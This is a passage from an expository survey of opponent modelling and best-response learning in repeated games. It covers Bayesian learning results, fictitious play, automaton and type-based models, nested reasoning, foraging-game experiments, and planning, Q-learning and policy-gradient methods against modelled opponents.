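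Fortnow and Whang score a policy by the lowest level to which its average payoff keeps returning, so no program scores above 2.5. A policy that differed from every program in the rounds the opponent checks would score 4, because those rounds are too rare to affect the average. No program can differ from itself, so every program scores at least 1.5 less per round than that policy, with or without a grace period.

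Like the password opponent, these opponents need a way to reward and punish the agent, so Dargaj and Simonsen's characterisation exempts games in which the agent's best reply always earns the same payoff. They also give exact conditions under which a policy with no computable best response can be part of a Nash equilibrium, and show that one can check efficiently whether a game meets them. In such an equilibrium the opponent has no reason to abandon its policy, which addresses the objection that it may be hurting itself merely to defeat the agent.

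In matching pennies, an agent can eventually learn to beat any opponent that is a polynomial-time program. It lists all such programs and assumes that it faces the first until it loses a round, then the second, and so on. Fortnow and Whang point out that it reaches a correct assumption in the end and wins from then on. This may take extremely long. The more basic difficulty is that two players cannot both succeed this way, since they cannot both win. The method beats every program on its list, so the list cannot include an opponent that uses the same method with heads and tails reversed.

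### Two learners trying to predict each other

In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (1993), Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer study two players who both do belief-state planning, each starting from its own belief about the other's policy. They assume that each player's initial belief gives positive probability to anything that has a positive probability of happening in actual play. This holds if each belief contains a "grain of truth", meaning that it gives some positive probability, however small, to the policy the other player is really using. They prove that, under this condition, both players' forecasts of future play become accurate and play comes to resemble a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

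A grain of truth limits how often the agent can predict its opponent's actions badly. Suppose the agent initially gives a probability of 1 per cent to its opponent's true policy, which never randomises. By Bayes' rule, the product of the probabilities that the agent gave, round by round, to the actions it then saw can never fall below 0.01. Each round in which the agent gave the actual action a probability of one half or less cuts this product at least in half, so there can be at most six such rounds, however long the game lasts.

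The theorem does not determine which equilibrium the players will approach, and in the prisoner's dilemma they could approach permanent defection. Their forecasts become accurate only for what happens in play, so two players who cooperate forever may both be wrong about how the other would respond to a defection.

Nachbar (1996), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, asks whether players can forecast accurately simply by keeping an open mind. No forecasting method is accurate against every opponent. For any method, there is an opponent that shows heads whenever the method gives heads a probability of at most one half, and tails otherwise, so every forecast is wrong by at least one half. A player therefore has to concentrate on some set of policies, and Nachbar asks whether it can choose that set without already knowing how the game will turn out.

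He wants each player to learn to predict the other whenever both use policies from such a set. The set should also contain a best response to each player's belief. Finally, it should be neutral, which means roughly that it doesn't depend on the payoffs, treats both players alike and includes deterministic policies. If a neutral set contains a policy, it must also contain trivial variants, such as the same policy with heads and tails swapped. The policies that remember at most five rounds form a neutral set, and so do those that a computer program can carry out.

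Nachbar proves that no beliefs can meet both requirements for a neutral set if the players are impatient enough and neither has an action in the stage game that is at least as good as the alternatives whatever the other player does. In matching pennies, rock-paper-scissors and the battle of the sexes (where two players want to make the same choice but each prefers a different one), the result holds however patient the players are. The prisoner's dilemma falls outside the theorem because defecting is always better in a single round.

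In matching pennies, for example, neutrality implies that for every deterministic policy in the agent's set, the opponent's set contains a policy that makes the winning move against it in every round. If the agent could learn to predict that opponent, it would foresee losing 1 a round when tossing a coin would average zero, and it would switch policies. So no deterministic policy in the set would be a best response to the agent's belief. Randomising doesn't help, because a randomised policy is a best response only if every deterministic policy it mixes is one too.

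Nachbar illustrates the conflict with two players who each give some probability to three policies: always heads, always tails and tossing a coin. A player that keeps to one of these policies is easy to predict, but an optimal player doesn't keep to any of them. It can show either side in round one, then play the winning answer to its opponent's first move in every later round, assuming that the opponent will keep repeating that move.

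Suppose both players do this and both open with heads. The player who wants the coins to match then shows heads for ever and the other shows tails for ever, so the matching player loses every round from the second onwards. It has seen one head followed by tails, which rules out always-heads and always-tails, so it concludes that its opponent is tossing a coin. It will still believe this after a thousand tails in a row. Every policy does equally well on average against a coin-tosser, so the player has no reason to change.

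Using a larger set does not solve the problem. If the set contains all policies that remember five rounds, the best response needs to remember more, and if it contains every policy a program can carry out, the best response is one that no program can carry out. A set of all policies does contain the best response, but the players can then no longer predict their opponents' play. Accepting nearly optimal play does not solve the problem either, at least if the set holds only deterministic policies and play must stay nearly optimal as the game goes on.

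Fictitious play has the same mismatch between what players believe and what they do. Each player forecasts as if the other ignored history, while both react to it. In matching pennies, the frequencies of heads and tails still approach one half, but in some larger games play cycles in a pattern that would be obvious to an outside observer.

Kalai and Lehrer's theorem remains true, but Nachbar's result makes its condition look far more demanding. With the three policies above, tossing a coin is optimal for a player only if that player gives no probability to always-heads or always-tails. So for both players to toss coins, they would have to hold equilibrium beliefs before the first round. Nachbar does not claim that learning must fail, or even that failure is likely.

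Dean Foster and Peyton Young proved a related impossibility result in 2001 without relying on neutral sets. *On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents* considers players who are uncertain about each other's payoffs, as in matching pennies when a small random amount is added to each payoff before play begins and each player knows only its own payoffs. In some games of this kind, perfectly rational players cannot learn to predict each other, whatever learning rules they use. Their forecasts differ substantially from the true probabilities in a positive fraction of rounds.

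The difficulty arises because an optimal player randomises only when its forecast leaves it exactly indifferent between its actions. At any other forecast it plays one action with certainty, and an opponent that foresaw this action would exploit it, giving the first player a reason to switch. For their forecasts to be accurate, each player would have to randomise at exactly the rate that leaves the other indifferent, but neither knows this rate because it depends on the other's private payoffs. The argument assumes that players optimise exactly, and it applies to games in which they want to outguess each other.

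### Agents that are only eventually rational

Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, argues that agents built on language models can reach equilibrium without special training. An agent is "reasonably reasoning" if it updates its beliefs about its opponents by Bayes' rule and if, for any margin of error, however small, its policy eventually stays within that margin of a best response to those beliefs. The second condition applies only to histories that occur in play. This condition suits language models because they pick their outputs partly at random and don't reliably maximise anything.

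Kang shows how an agent that samples can meet the second condition. In each round, the agent draws one candidate policy at random according to its belief and plays a best response to that candidate. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the expected loss from using one draw instead of the whole belief is at most the probability that two independent draws differ. For a belief split 90 to 10 between two candidates, this bound is 0.18. As the belief settles on one candidate, the loss goes to zero.

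The convergence theorem also assumes that all players learn to predict how play will continue. With probability one, the rest of the game then eventually comes as close as desired to an approximate Nash equilibrium and stays that close. The theorem doesn't specify how many rounds this takes.

Part of this improves on the conditions in Nachbar's theorem, because a player that needs accurate forecasts only along the path its own choices produce has less to learn than one that must be able to predict every policy in a neutral set. Kang takes this idea from a 2022 paper by Thomas Norman, who found that the conflict between predicting and optimising remains in one class of games. In these games, every player would get less by announcing its action and facing the opponent's best reply than the lowest payoff the opponent could force on it if its action were secret. In matching pennies, for example,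 these payoffs are −1 and 0. Kang excludes this class by assumption.

In the remaining game, the battle of the sexes, the result depends on which policies are on the agents' lists. To guarantee accurate forecasts for the sampling agents, Kang assumes that each has a finite list of candidate policies that includes the other's true policy. If the other agent is also a learner, its true policy is the entire rule by which it infers and responds. The lists for which Kang verifies the assumption contain no such rule. The list for this game consists of eight fixed sequences, such as always making the same choice or alternating. An agent that works out which sequence it faces and then responds to it is not following any of the eight, just as the optimal players in Nachbar's example were not following any of their three policies.

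Kang's verification therefore covers an opponent that simply carries out a listed policy. For the prisoner's dilemma, the list also has to omit always-cooperate, which looks the same as grim trigger until someone defects. The theorem holds under its assumptions, but when both agents are learning, these include the grain of truth that Nachbar had shown to be hard to justify.

Kang had two copies of Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open-weight language model, play five games against each other. Kang ran each game 20 times, for at least 200 rounds per run. The games were the prisoner's dilemma, the battle of the sexes, a game of price promotions between two brands, a game between a helper and a recipient who may shirk, and a game between a buyer and a seller who may supply poor quality.

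Kang compared three procedures. In the first, the model chose an action directly, with its reasoning switched off. In the second, it predicted the opponent's next action and then chose the best reply for that round. In the third, it picked the opponent's policy from a list, and ordinary software then simulated the possible replies and played the best one. The table gives the share of rounds 190 to 200 in which both players' actions matched the description in the left column.

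| | Direct choice | Predict, then act | Infer policy, then plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any equilibrium | 100% in four games, 0% in the buyer–seller game | 100% in all games | 100% in all games |
| A particular cooperative equilibrium | 0% in all games | 0% in all games | 99.5–100% |
| The same, with payoffs unknown at the start | 0–10% | 0–15% | 73–79% |

The prompt described the cooperative policies and told each copy to expect strongly that the other would follow its part, so Kang presents the experiment as a test of whether the agents can carry out a cooperative plan once they have favourable beliefs. The striking contrast in the second row therefore does not show whether they can discover each other's policies. In the prisoner's dilemma, the predict-then-act procedure was unlikely to succeed even with perfect forecasts, because it considers only the current round. The third procedure could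 look further ahead because the software did the planning. The third procedure also inferred the opponent's policy afresh in every round, whereas the convergence result for sampling agents assumes that an agent continues with the plan it has selected.

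## How does an agent build a model of its opponent?

*Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017) defines an opponent model as a function that takes part of the history of play and predicts some property of the opponent, such as its next action, type or goal. Each kind of model must assume something about the opponent, and it fails when that assumption is false.

### Counting actions

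Fictitious play, which George Brown introduced in 1951, assumes that the opponent draws its actions from a fixed probability distribution. After t rounds, the agent estimates the probability that the opponent will play action o next as n(o)/t, where n(o) is the number of times the opponent has played o. The agent then chooses the action that maximises its expected payoff in the next round alone.

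*A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011) describes the same model in Bayesian terms, with a Dirichlet distribution as the starting belief. In effect, the agent begins with a few imaginary observations. If it starts with one head and one tail, a first real head raises its forecast of heads to 2/3 instead of 1.

Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that if both players use fictitious play in a zero-sum game, the frequencies of their actions approach an equilibrium. Lloyd Shapley found in 1964 that in other games they can fail to do so. In his version of rock-paper-scissors, the winner gets 2, the loser gets 1, and both get 0 for a tie. From some opening choices, the players repeat the same cycle of actions forever, staying at each step longer than at the one before.

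Playing at equilibrium frequencies does not protect a fictitious player from an opponent that can predict its counts. In the earlier matching-pennies example, the agent could exploit such a player only every second round, because it could not predict how the player would break ties. *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2026) studies learners that react only to these counts and break ties in a fixed order. If the learner shows heads whenever its counts are level, the agent can win every round by alternating between heads and tails. Both players then show heads exactly half the time, but the learner cannot detect the pattern because its counts do not record the order of the moves.

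### Counting separately for each situation

The agent can keep a separate set of counts for each recent history. With a one-round memory in the prisoner's dilemma, this makes a table with four rows. After every round, the agent adds 1 to the count for the opponent's action in the row that applied, and it predicts the opponent's next action from the frequencies in the current row. This table can represent tit-for-tat exactly.

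The agent has to decide how many past rounds its table should cover. A five-round memory has 1,024 rows, so a thousand rounds of play provide less than one observation per row on average. But if the memory is too short, the agent can choose a bad policy even when all its forecasts have been correct. For example, tit-for-two-tats defects only after the agent has defected twice in a row. If an agent with a one-round table tests this opponent with only single defections, the opponent always cooperates. The table then predicts cooperation whatever the agent does, and the best response to the table is to defect for ever. The opponent cooperates for two more rounds, then defects for ever as well. The best response to the opponent's real policy is to alternate between defecting and cooperating, which earns the agent 3.5 a round.

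Albrecht and Stone describe two ways to choose the memory automatically. Jensen and colleagues keep counts for every subset of the last few observations and predict from whichever subset gives the most confident forecast. Chakraborty and Stone use the shortest memory whose forecasts are close to those of the longest. Neither method would have helped against tit-for-two-tats, because the record contained no two consecutive defections from which a model with a longer memory could have learned.

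Agents can also fill the empty rows with informed estimates. In poker, Ganzfried and Sandholm start from an equilibrium policy and shift the model towards the opponent's observed frequencies as evidence comes in. Case-based methods predict from the most similar recorded situations, which requires a measure of similarity that suits the game.

### Learning a finite automaton

A table needs a row for every recent history, even if the opponent treats most of them alike. Carmel and Markovitch (1996), in *Learning Models of Intelligent Agents*, instead infer a finite automaton from the agent's moves and the opponent's replies. After each round, their algorithm checks whether the current automaton would have produced the action the opponent took. If not, it adds states or transitions, looking for the smallest automaton that fits the whole record.

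An agent that has only cooperated with a tit-for-tat opponent needs just one state in its model, in which the opponent cooperates. When the agent first defects, the opponent defects in reply. This contradicts the model, so the algorithm adds a second state, in which the opponent defects. The agent has not yet tested where cooperation leads from the second state. If it leads back to the first, the opponent is playing tit-for-tat; otherwise it may be playing grim trigger.

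*Exploration and Adaptation in Multiagent Systems* (1997), by the same two researchers, tested an agent that learns an automaton model of its opponent in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The agent did better than non-adaptive and reinforcement-learning agents, and deliberate exploration significantly improved its performance.

Albrecht and Stone cite proofs that finding a small automaton that fits the opponent's past actions is NP-complete, even approximately, so no known method solves every case in polynomial time. The approach also assumes that the opponent never randomises. If the opponent chooses its actions by tossing a coin, the algorithm has to fit a rule to each toss, so the automaton keeps growing and still can't predict the next one. Panella and Gmytrasiewicz avoid this by learning automata with random actions. *Existence of Multiagent Equilibria with Limited Agents* (2011) points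 out that if the opponent is itself learning, the automaton for a common algorithm such as Q-learning could be intractably large. An agent that learns an automaton and computes a response to it must also be more powerful than the opponent it models, so two such agents cannot model each other.

The password opponents of the previous section seemed implausible because they rewarded the agent at their own expense. *Learn Your Opponent's Strategy (in Polynomial Time)!* (Mor, Goldman and Rosenschein, 1996) shows that opponents with better reasons for their behaviour can be just as hard to learn. Its opponent expects a fixed cycle of moves that gives both players an acceptable payoff. If the agent departs from the cycle, the opponent punishes it until the agent plays a secret sequence. An agent that doesn't know the cycle has an even chance of leaving it at each new step, so it has one chance in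 1,024 of following a ten-step cycle without a mistake, and otherwise has to find the secret sequence.

Mor and colleagues consider opponents that use the simplest automaton for a given pair of average payoffs. Such an automaton has one cycle and one plain run of punishment, and it groups identical states together. There are fewer than 24Q³ such automata with Q states, so fewer than 24,000 with ten states, and an agent can learn which one it faces in polynomial time. However, the agent has to assume that its opponent prefers simple policies.

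### Choosing from a list of types

An agent that already has a list of complete policies, called types, only needs to find out which one its opponent is using. Its model is a probability for each type, which it updates by Bayes' rule, as in belief-state planning. A type can be any program that turns a history into action probabilities.

Suppose the list contains tit-for-tat and a player who tosses a fair coin, and the agent initially considers them equally likely. Tit-for-tat makes the move its rule prescribes with probability 1, while the coin-tosser makes each move with probability 1/2. After five moves that all match tit-for-tat, the odds in its favour are 2⁵ (32) to 1. Each further match doubles the odds, and a single move that doesn't match rules tit-for-tat out.

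The odds between tit-for-tat and always-cooperate, by contrast, never change while the agent only cooperates, because both types predict the same moves with certainty.

*Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) extends Kalai and Lehrer's theorem on accurate forecasts to games with states. But an agent whose forecasts have become accurate may still never identify its opponent's type. In one of the paper's examples, both types cooperate after cooperation. After a defection, one type switches to permanent defection with probability 0.1 and the other with probability 0.5. If the agent defects once and the opponent never cooperates again, the agent's belief in the second type rises from 50 to 83 per cent. It then stays there, because both types now defect with certainty and the agent's forecast is the same for either one.

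A list of types that omits the true one can make the agent certain of a false one. Suppose the opponent shows heads 70 per cent of the time, but the agent considers only a 50 per cent type and a 95 per cent type. After 70 heads in 100 rounds, the odds favour the 50 per cent type by about 30 billion to one. The agent concludes that it has nothing to exploit in matching pennies, although it could earn 0.4 a round by always showing heads. The posterior compares the types only with each other, so it cannot reveal that all of them are wrong. The agent needs a separate test of whether its favoured type could have produced the record. Such a test would count against the 50 per cent type here, because a fair coin shows at least 70 heads in 100 tosses only about once in 25,000 attempts. Albrecht and colleagues developed an automatic test of this kind that runs during play.

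Because Bayes' rule multiplies probabilities, the posterior can also fail when the opponent changes type. If the only types are one that always plays A and one that always plays B, an opponent that switches between them soon rules out both, and the posterior is undefined. Adding the probabilities that each type gave to the observed moves avoids this problem, but it can misjudge a fixed opponent. If the opponent always plays A and the alternative type chooses between A and B by tossing a fair coin, the sums settle at a ratio of two to one, so the belief in the correct type never rises above 2/3.

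### Encoding play as a vector

A neural encoder turns the opponent's observed play into a vector, a row of numbers that another network uses to choose the agent's actions, so it doesn't need a list of policies. *Opponent Modeling in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016) introduced an early version, the deep reinforcement opponent network (DRON). One part of DRON computes the vector and another estimates each action's long-run reward. Training adjusts both parts to make these estimates more accurate, so the vector only needs to contain whatever helps the agent get more reward. In one variant, several expert networks estimate the reward, and the opponent's play determines how much weight each expert gets. Training the network to also predict properties of the opponent explicitly brought limited improvement.

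LIAM (Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht, 2021) trains its encoder to produce a vector from which a second network can reconstruct the other player's observations and actions. In play, the encoder uses only the agent's own observations and actions. *To be a fast adaptive learner* (2021) instead treats the task as retrieval, using the history of the current game to look up a vector that estimates the opponent's future behaviour.

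These encoders do most of their learning before the game, from a population of training opponents. They can then adapt within a few rounds without changing their weights, since each new observation changes the vector. However, they may misidentify an opponent unlike those in training. Like the earlier agent whose list omitted grim trigger, an encoder that was never trained against grim trigger may mistake it for tit-for-tat, and the agent can't tell from the vector alone that the opponent is new.

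### Inferring the opponent's goal

The methods so far look for regularities in the opponent's behaviour. An agent that knows the opponent's goals can also predict what it will do in situations that have not come up before. To infer those goals, the agent assumes that the opponent chooses actions that serve them well, so each observed choice narrows down what the goals could be.

Suppose the opponent values each point the agent earns at w times a point of its own. In a single-round prisoner's dilemma where cooperating lowers the opponent's score by 1 point and raises the agent's by 3, the opponent cooperates only if w is at least 1/3. In a repeated game, a selfish but patient opponent might also cooperate because it expects the agent to retaliate if it defects. In a round that both players know is the last, the selfish opponent would defect, while an opponent with w above 1/3 would still cooperate.

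Albrecht and Stone describe a method by Carmel and Markovitch for board games such as checkers. It assumes the opponent looks a certain number of moves ahead and scores positions by a weighted sum of features. For each search depth, the agent finds the weights whose predicted moves best match the observed ones, then keeps the depth that fits best. Other methods match the opponent's moves against a library of plans. Most assume the opponent doesn't know it is being watched, but an opponent that does know may start towards one goal to hide another.

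Petran and Edelkamp (2027), in *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, infer an opponent's goals in games where two players collect food on a grid. The agent sees only part of the grid. A transformer, a neural network suited to sequences, takes up to 50 past observations and the changes between them, and outputs a heatmap of the probability that each square is the opponent's destination.

The opponent never reveals its destination, so the training procedure infers it after the episode ends. It goes backwards through the record and labels each step with the next food the opponent reached, or with the opponent's final position if it reached none. It then blurs each label over neighbouring squares, so that a near miss is penalised less than a distant one, and adjusts the network to bring its heatmaps closer to these labels.

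### Modelling an opponent that models the agent

An opponent may choose its actions by predicting what the agent will do. To anticipate those actions, the agent needs to model how the opponent models it. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's interactive POMDP adds the opponent's possible models to the hidden state. Some of these are simple rules, such as fictitious play or a finite automaton. Others describe a rational player with its own payoffs and beliefs, which may include beliefs about the agent.

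The agent updates its belief in two steps. First, it works out what each candidate opponent would have done and reweights the candidates by how well this matches the action it saw. Then, for each candidate, it works out what that opponent would have observed and updates that opponent's simulated belief.

If beliefs about beliefs nest without end, an agent can only approximate the exact solution. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014) gives the usual finite version, in which a level-0 agent considers only the physical state and an agent at each higher level also considers opponents that reason one level lower. The computation still grows quickly with each level. *Neural Amortized Inference for Nested Multi-agent Reasoning* (2023) explains that inferring what the other player believes requires simulating its planning, and planning requires simulating how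 the agent's own actions will change those beliefs. If every simulated player considers ten models of the other, a level-three agent must simulate 10 + 100 + 1,000 players, unless it can merge some of them. *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) reduces the computation to polynomial time by assuming that the opponent plans as if it could see the full state.

A simpler approach keeps only the levels of reasoning. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose a level-0 player tends to show rock. A level-1 player expects this and shows paper, a level-2 player shows scissors and a level-3 player shows rock. Each level beats the one directly below it. But the level-2 player's scissors lose to the level-0 player's rock, so a player who reasons further ahead can lose to one who doesn't reason at all.

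The same mismatch can occur when the players want to coordinate. *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) argues that two agents are more likely to succeed if their levels differ by exactly one, because the higher-level agent is then right about how the other thinks. It proposes estimating the partner's level during play. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) describes a rock-paper-scissors model that estimates its opponent's level in this way. The model keeps a probability for each possible level, updates these probabilities after every round, and uses them to weight the levels' predictions.

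Each additional level also requires a larger internal state. The simulated players in *Beyond Successful Play* (2026) have a state of 2 numbers at level 0, 13 at level 1 and 37 at level 2. Knowing such a player's current forecast may not be enough to predict how it will learn from the next round, because the forecast only summarises this state.

### Predicting well and choosing well

A model can predict almost perfectly and still lead to poor decisions. In the prisoner's dilemma, a fictitious player always defects, because defection is the best single-round reply to any forecast. Tit-for-tat cooperates with it once, then defects in every later round. By round 100, the fictitious player gives defection a probability of about 99 per cent and is right every time, but it earns 1 a round when it could have earned 3. Its model cannot represent how the opponent would respond to cooperation.

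A poor forecast may do no harm. If an opponent in matching pennies shows heads 60 per cent of the time and the agent estimates 95 per cent, the agent still plays the best response. Accuracy matters where an error would change the agent's choice, and this includes predictions about actions the agent has not tried.

Even perfect knowledge of the opponent's next action may not be enough for an agent to earn the most over many rounds. Ahmadi and colleagues construct a game in which an agent that always plays the best reply to its opponent's next action earns 1 a round. The agent could instead steer the opponent's counts by sometimes playing an action that earns nothing, and so win a large prize every second round. With a prize of 10, it would average 5 a round.

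The value of an opponent model is the difference between the reward the agent gets with it and the reward it would have got without it. *Double Deep Q-Learning in Opponent Modeling* (2022) reports that a learner with opponent features and a mixture of expert networks scored higher on two tasks than the same learner without them. The higher score alone doesn't establish why the agent improved. The additional network might have supplied useful predictions during play, or only made training easier.

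### What the foraging experiments found

Petran and Edelkamp separate these two explanations. Their games use 11-by-11 grids. The dense map has five pieces of food close together in the centre, and the sparse map has seven spread out behind walls. A player scores 1 for each piece it reaches first, or 0.5 if both players arrive together. Players can see two squares away in thick fog and five in thin fog, but never through walls. By symmetry, equally good players should each collect half the food, so the value of the game is 2.5 on the dense map and 3.5 on the sparse one.

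The comparison agent is a deep Q-network (DQN), which uses a neural network to estimate the long-run payoff of each action. The other agent uses the same network but also takes the heatmap as input. Both trained against a greedy opponent that heads for the nearest food and gives up a target when it believes the agent is closer. One training setting updates each estimate from only the next reward. Another uses the next three rewards, which helps when rewards are rare. Each setting had three training runs.

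With one-step training, plain DQN often failed. On the sparse map, one run collapsed in thick fog, and all three runs in thin fog ended at 37 to 46 per cent of the game's value. The agent with the opponent model never collapsed on either map. With three-step training, both agents learned the sparse map, but the agent with the opponent model reached 95 to 99.9 per cent of the game's value, compared with 77 to 88 per cent for plain DQN.

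Petran and Edelkamp then replaced the heatmap with zeros after training, so that the agent had to play without its predictions. They tested both agents against the greedy opponent, a simple opponent that picks a piece of food at random and heads for it, and a tracker that sees the whole grid and tries to reach the food nearest the agent before the agent does. The table shows the agent's average advantage over plain DQN on the sparse map, in pieces of food per game, first with the heatmap and then without it.

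| Opponent | Fog | Three-step training | One-step training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Thick | +0.64 → −0.47 | +0.71 → +0.28 |
| Greedy | Thin | +0.41 → −0.07 | +1.50 → +0.84 |
| Simple | Thick | +0.31 → −0.37 | +0.66 → +0.42 |
| Simple | Thin | +0.52 → +0.28 | +1.16 → +0.92 |
| Tracker | Thick | +0.12 → −0.26 | +0.52 → +0.52 |
| Tracker | Thin | +0.02 → −0.10 | +1.13 → +0.87 |

After three-step training, removing the heatmap eliminated the advantage in five of the six cases, so the agent had been relying on the heatmap's predictions during play. After one-step training, much of the advantage remained, so the opponent model had mainly helped the agent learn. Against the greedy opponent on the dense map in thick fog, the advantage over plain DQN likewise fell only from 0.57 to 0.53.

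The losses after three-step training probably overstate the value of the predictions. In most of these cases, the blanked agent did worse than plain DQN, which never had a heatmap. A network trained with a heatmap may respond badly to a blank one for reasons beyond the lost information. The cause of the steadier learning is also uncertain. The heatmap summarises past observations that plain DQN does not receive, and access to those observations may have helped as much as inferring goals did. The figures for thick fog with one-step training leave out the collapsed run. With only three runs per setting, some of the smaller differences could be due to chance. The simple opponent was only partly new, because the data used to pre-train the opponent model included its games.

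That pre-training was necessary because, when the opponent model and the DQN started learning together, the early heatmaps were noise. The DQN learned to ignore them and rarely began using them later.

The advantage shrank or vanished under three conditions. Against the tracker, after three-step training, it was 0.12 in thick fog and 0.02 in thin fog, both smaller than the variation between runs. The tracker's goal depends on where the agent is, which the agent already knows. On the dense map, the advantage was at most 0.23 wherever plain DQN had trained successfully, since an agent that loses one piece of food can soon reach another. Finally, Petran and Edelkamp gave both agents a running map of the estimated positions of the food and the opponent. On the sparse map, this reduced the advantage in thin fog from 0.96 to 0.04, averaged over both kinds of training. In thick fog, where the opponent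 is out of sight more often, it fell only from 0.90 to 0.60.

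## How does an agent learn a good response from a model?

An opponent model only predicts what the opponent will do, so the agent still needs a policy that uses the prediction to improve its payoff. The agent can compute this policy from the model, learn it by playing, or prepare many responses before the match and choose among them during play.

### Planning inside the model

The most direct method is to treat the model as the opponent's true policy. The agent puts the predicted action probabilities into R and P and solves the Bellman equation by repeated sweeps, as it did for tit-for-tat. If the game has too many states for that, the agent can use tree search, which considers only situations that could follow from the current one. It simulates many continuations, drawing the opponent's moves from the model, and runs more simulations of the moves that have done best so far. At some depth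 it stops and estimates the value of the position reached, often with a neural network. The agent can do all of this without playing another round against the opponent.

Small errors in the model grow as the agent looks further ahead. Suppose the opponent plays the one-round version of grim trigger, which cooperates whenever both players cooperated in the previous round, but the agent estimates the probability of this cooperation at 0.95 instead of 1. Under the model, every round then carries a 5 per cent risk of permanent breakdown, and cooperation has only a 36 per cent chance of lasting 20 rounds, when in reality it is certain to last. At γ = 0.9, continued cooperation is worth 22.8 under the model, but its true value is 30. The agent still correctly chooses to cooperate, because defection is worth only 12.9 under the model. It would switch to defecting only if its estimate of the probability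 that the opponent cooperates after mutual cooperation fell below about 0.61.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based Multi-agent Policy Optimization with Adaptive Opponent-wise Rollouts*, prove a limit on this kind of error. Their agent starts from a recorded situation and simulates k steps ahead. Its simulated payoff differs from the real one by at most

2 r_max [ kε + (k + 1) Σⱼ εⱼ + terms that shrink as k grows ]

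where r_max is the largest reward, ε is the error in the agent's model of the game, and εⱼ is the error in its model of opponent j. The remaining terms reflect how far the players have moved away from the policies that produced the recorded situations. Looking further ahead makes the agent less dependent on old records but multiplies the errors in its models. In a repeated game with known payoffs, ε is zero, so the only model errors left are those about the opponents.

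Zhang and colleagues therefore have the agent use more accurate opponent models for more steps of a simulation. If the longest simulation is ten steps and the models of three opponents have errors of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.1, the agent uses them for ten, four and two steps respectively. For the remaining steps, the agent asks the real opponents what they would do in the simulated situation. The method needed less real play than the alternatives in both cooperative and competitive tasks, but a rival would have little reason to reveal what it would do.

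### Learning from the rounds themselves

Reinforcement learning needs no explicit model because the agent adjusts its behaviour directly to the rewards it receives. In Q-learning, the agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the discounted payoff from taking action a in state s and choosing well afterwards. When it earns r and reaches state s′, it makes the update

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

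The expression in brackets is the difference between the value estimated from the latest round and the agent's previous estimate. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets the fraction of this difference that the agent adds to its previous estimate. The opponent's policy does not appear in the formula, but it determines how often each reward and next state occur, so averaging over many rounds takes the place of R and P in the Bellman equation.

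Against tit-for-tat, the agent has only four values to estimate. When the opponent is about to cooperate, the correct values are 30 for cooperating and 28.3 for defecting. When it is about to defect, they are 27 and 25.3. If the agent learns with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, each round of mutual cooperation closes 1 per cent of the gap between its estimate and 30, so an agent that starts from zero is only halfway to 30 after 69 such rounds. By contrast, an agent with a correct model found the right action in two sweeps of computation.

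Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy itself. If θ stands for the policy's parameters, such as the weights of a neural network, and J(θ) for its expected payoff, the update is

θ ← θ + α ∇J(θ), where ∇J(θ) = E[ G Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ; θ) ]

Here G is the total payoff from one game. The agent estimates the expectation by playing, and the update makes actions more likely if they occurred in games with high payoffs. The probability of a whole game is the product of the agent's action probabilities, the opponent's action probabilities and the chances built into the rules. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum in which only the agent's part depends on θ, so the opponent's policy drops out.

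This last step requires the opponent to keep the same policy while the agent changes its own, as tit-for-tat does. If the opponent revises its policy whenever the agent updates θ, the formula omits part of the update's effect. Q-learning has a similar weakness, because its estimates then mix rounds against different policies. Wong, Bäck and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, call this the moving-target problem, and Lin and colleagues point out that it invalidates the convergence guarantees of single-agent algorithms.

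Against an opponent whose policy does not change, reinforcement learning can come close to a best response. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) combines it with a tree search that uses the opponent's actual policy. One of the tests is Leduc poker, a small game played with two jacks, two queens and two kings. Each player receives a private card and bets, then a public card is revealed and they bet again. With neural networks, the method recovered 86 per cent of what an exact best response gains against a random player, and 93 per cent against a trained agent. Learning took 150 seconds and the exact calculation took 30 millionths of a second, so learning makes sense only in games too large for the exact calculation.

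In a version of Texas hold'em with about 4 × 10¹³ distinguishable situations, the method recovered 99 per cent of the possible gain against a random player but 69 per cent against one that always calls. In chess, it learned to beat an early version of a program modelled on AlphaZero but none of the later ones. Timbers and colleagues think the learner never won against the later versions and so had no reward to learn from.

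A response can be very effective against one opponent without being good play in general. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained policies against KataGo, a superhuman Go program, and won more than 97 per cent of games. The policies won by leading KataGo into serious blunders, not by playing Go well. The attack also worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training.

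### One policy for many opponents

An agent that will meet many opponents can learn a single policy that takes the opponent model as an input. Lin and colleagues write this as

aₜ ~ π( · | m(hₜ), hₜ )

where hₜ is the history and m turns it into an estimate of the opponent's policy. The same network can then defect when the estimate points to always-cooperate and cooperate when it points to tit-for-tat. The network can also respond to opponents that fall between those it has trained against, though nothing guarantees that the response will be good.

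*StratFormer* (Caen, Winands and Soemers, 2026) trains a neural network agent to play Leduc poker. The network's input includes how often the opponent has folded, called and raised, both overall and in four specific situations. The network first learns to predict the opponent's actions while the agent follows an equilibrium policy. Ordinary software computes the exact best response to each of 50 training opponents, and the network then learns to copy these responses. For opponents close to equilibrium, it copies a blend of the best response and equilibrium play.

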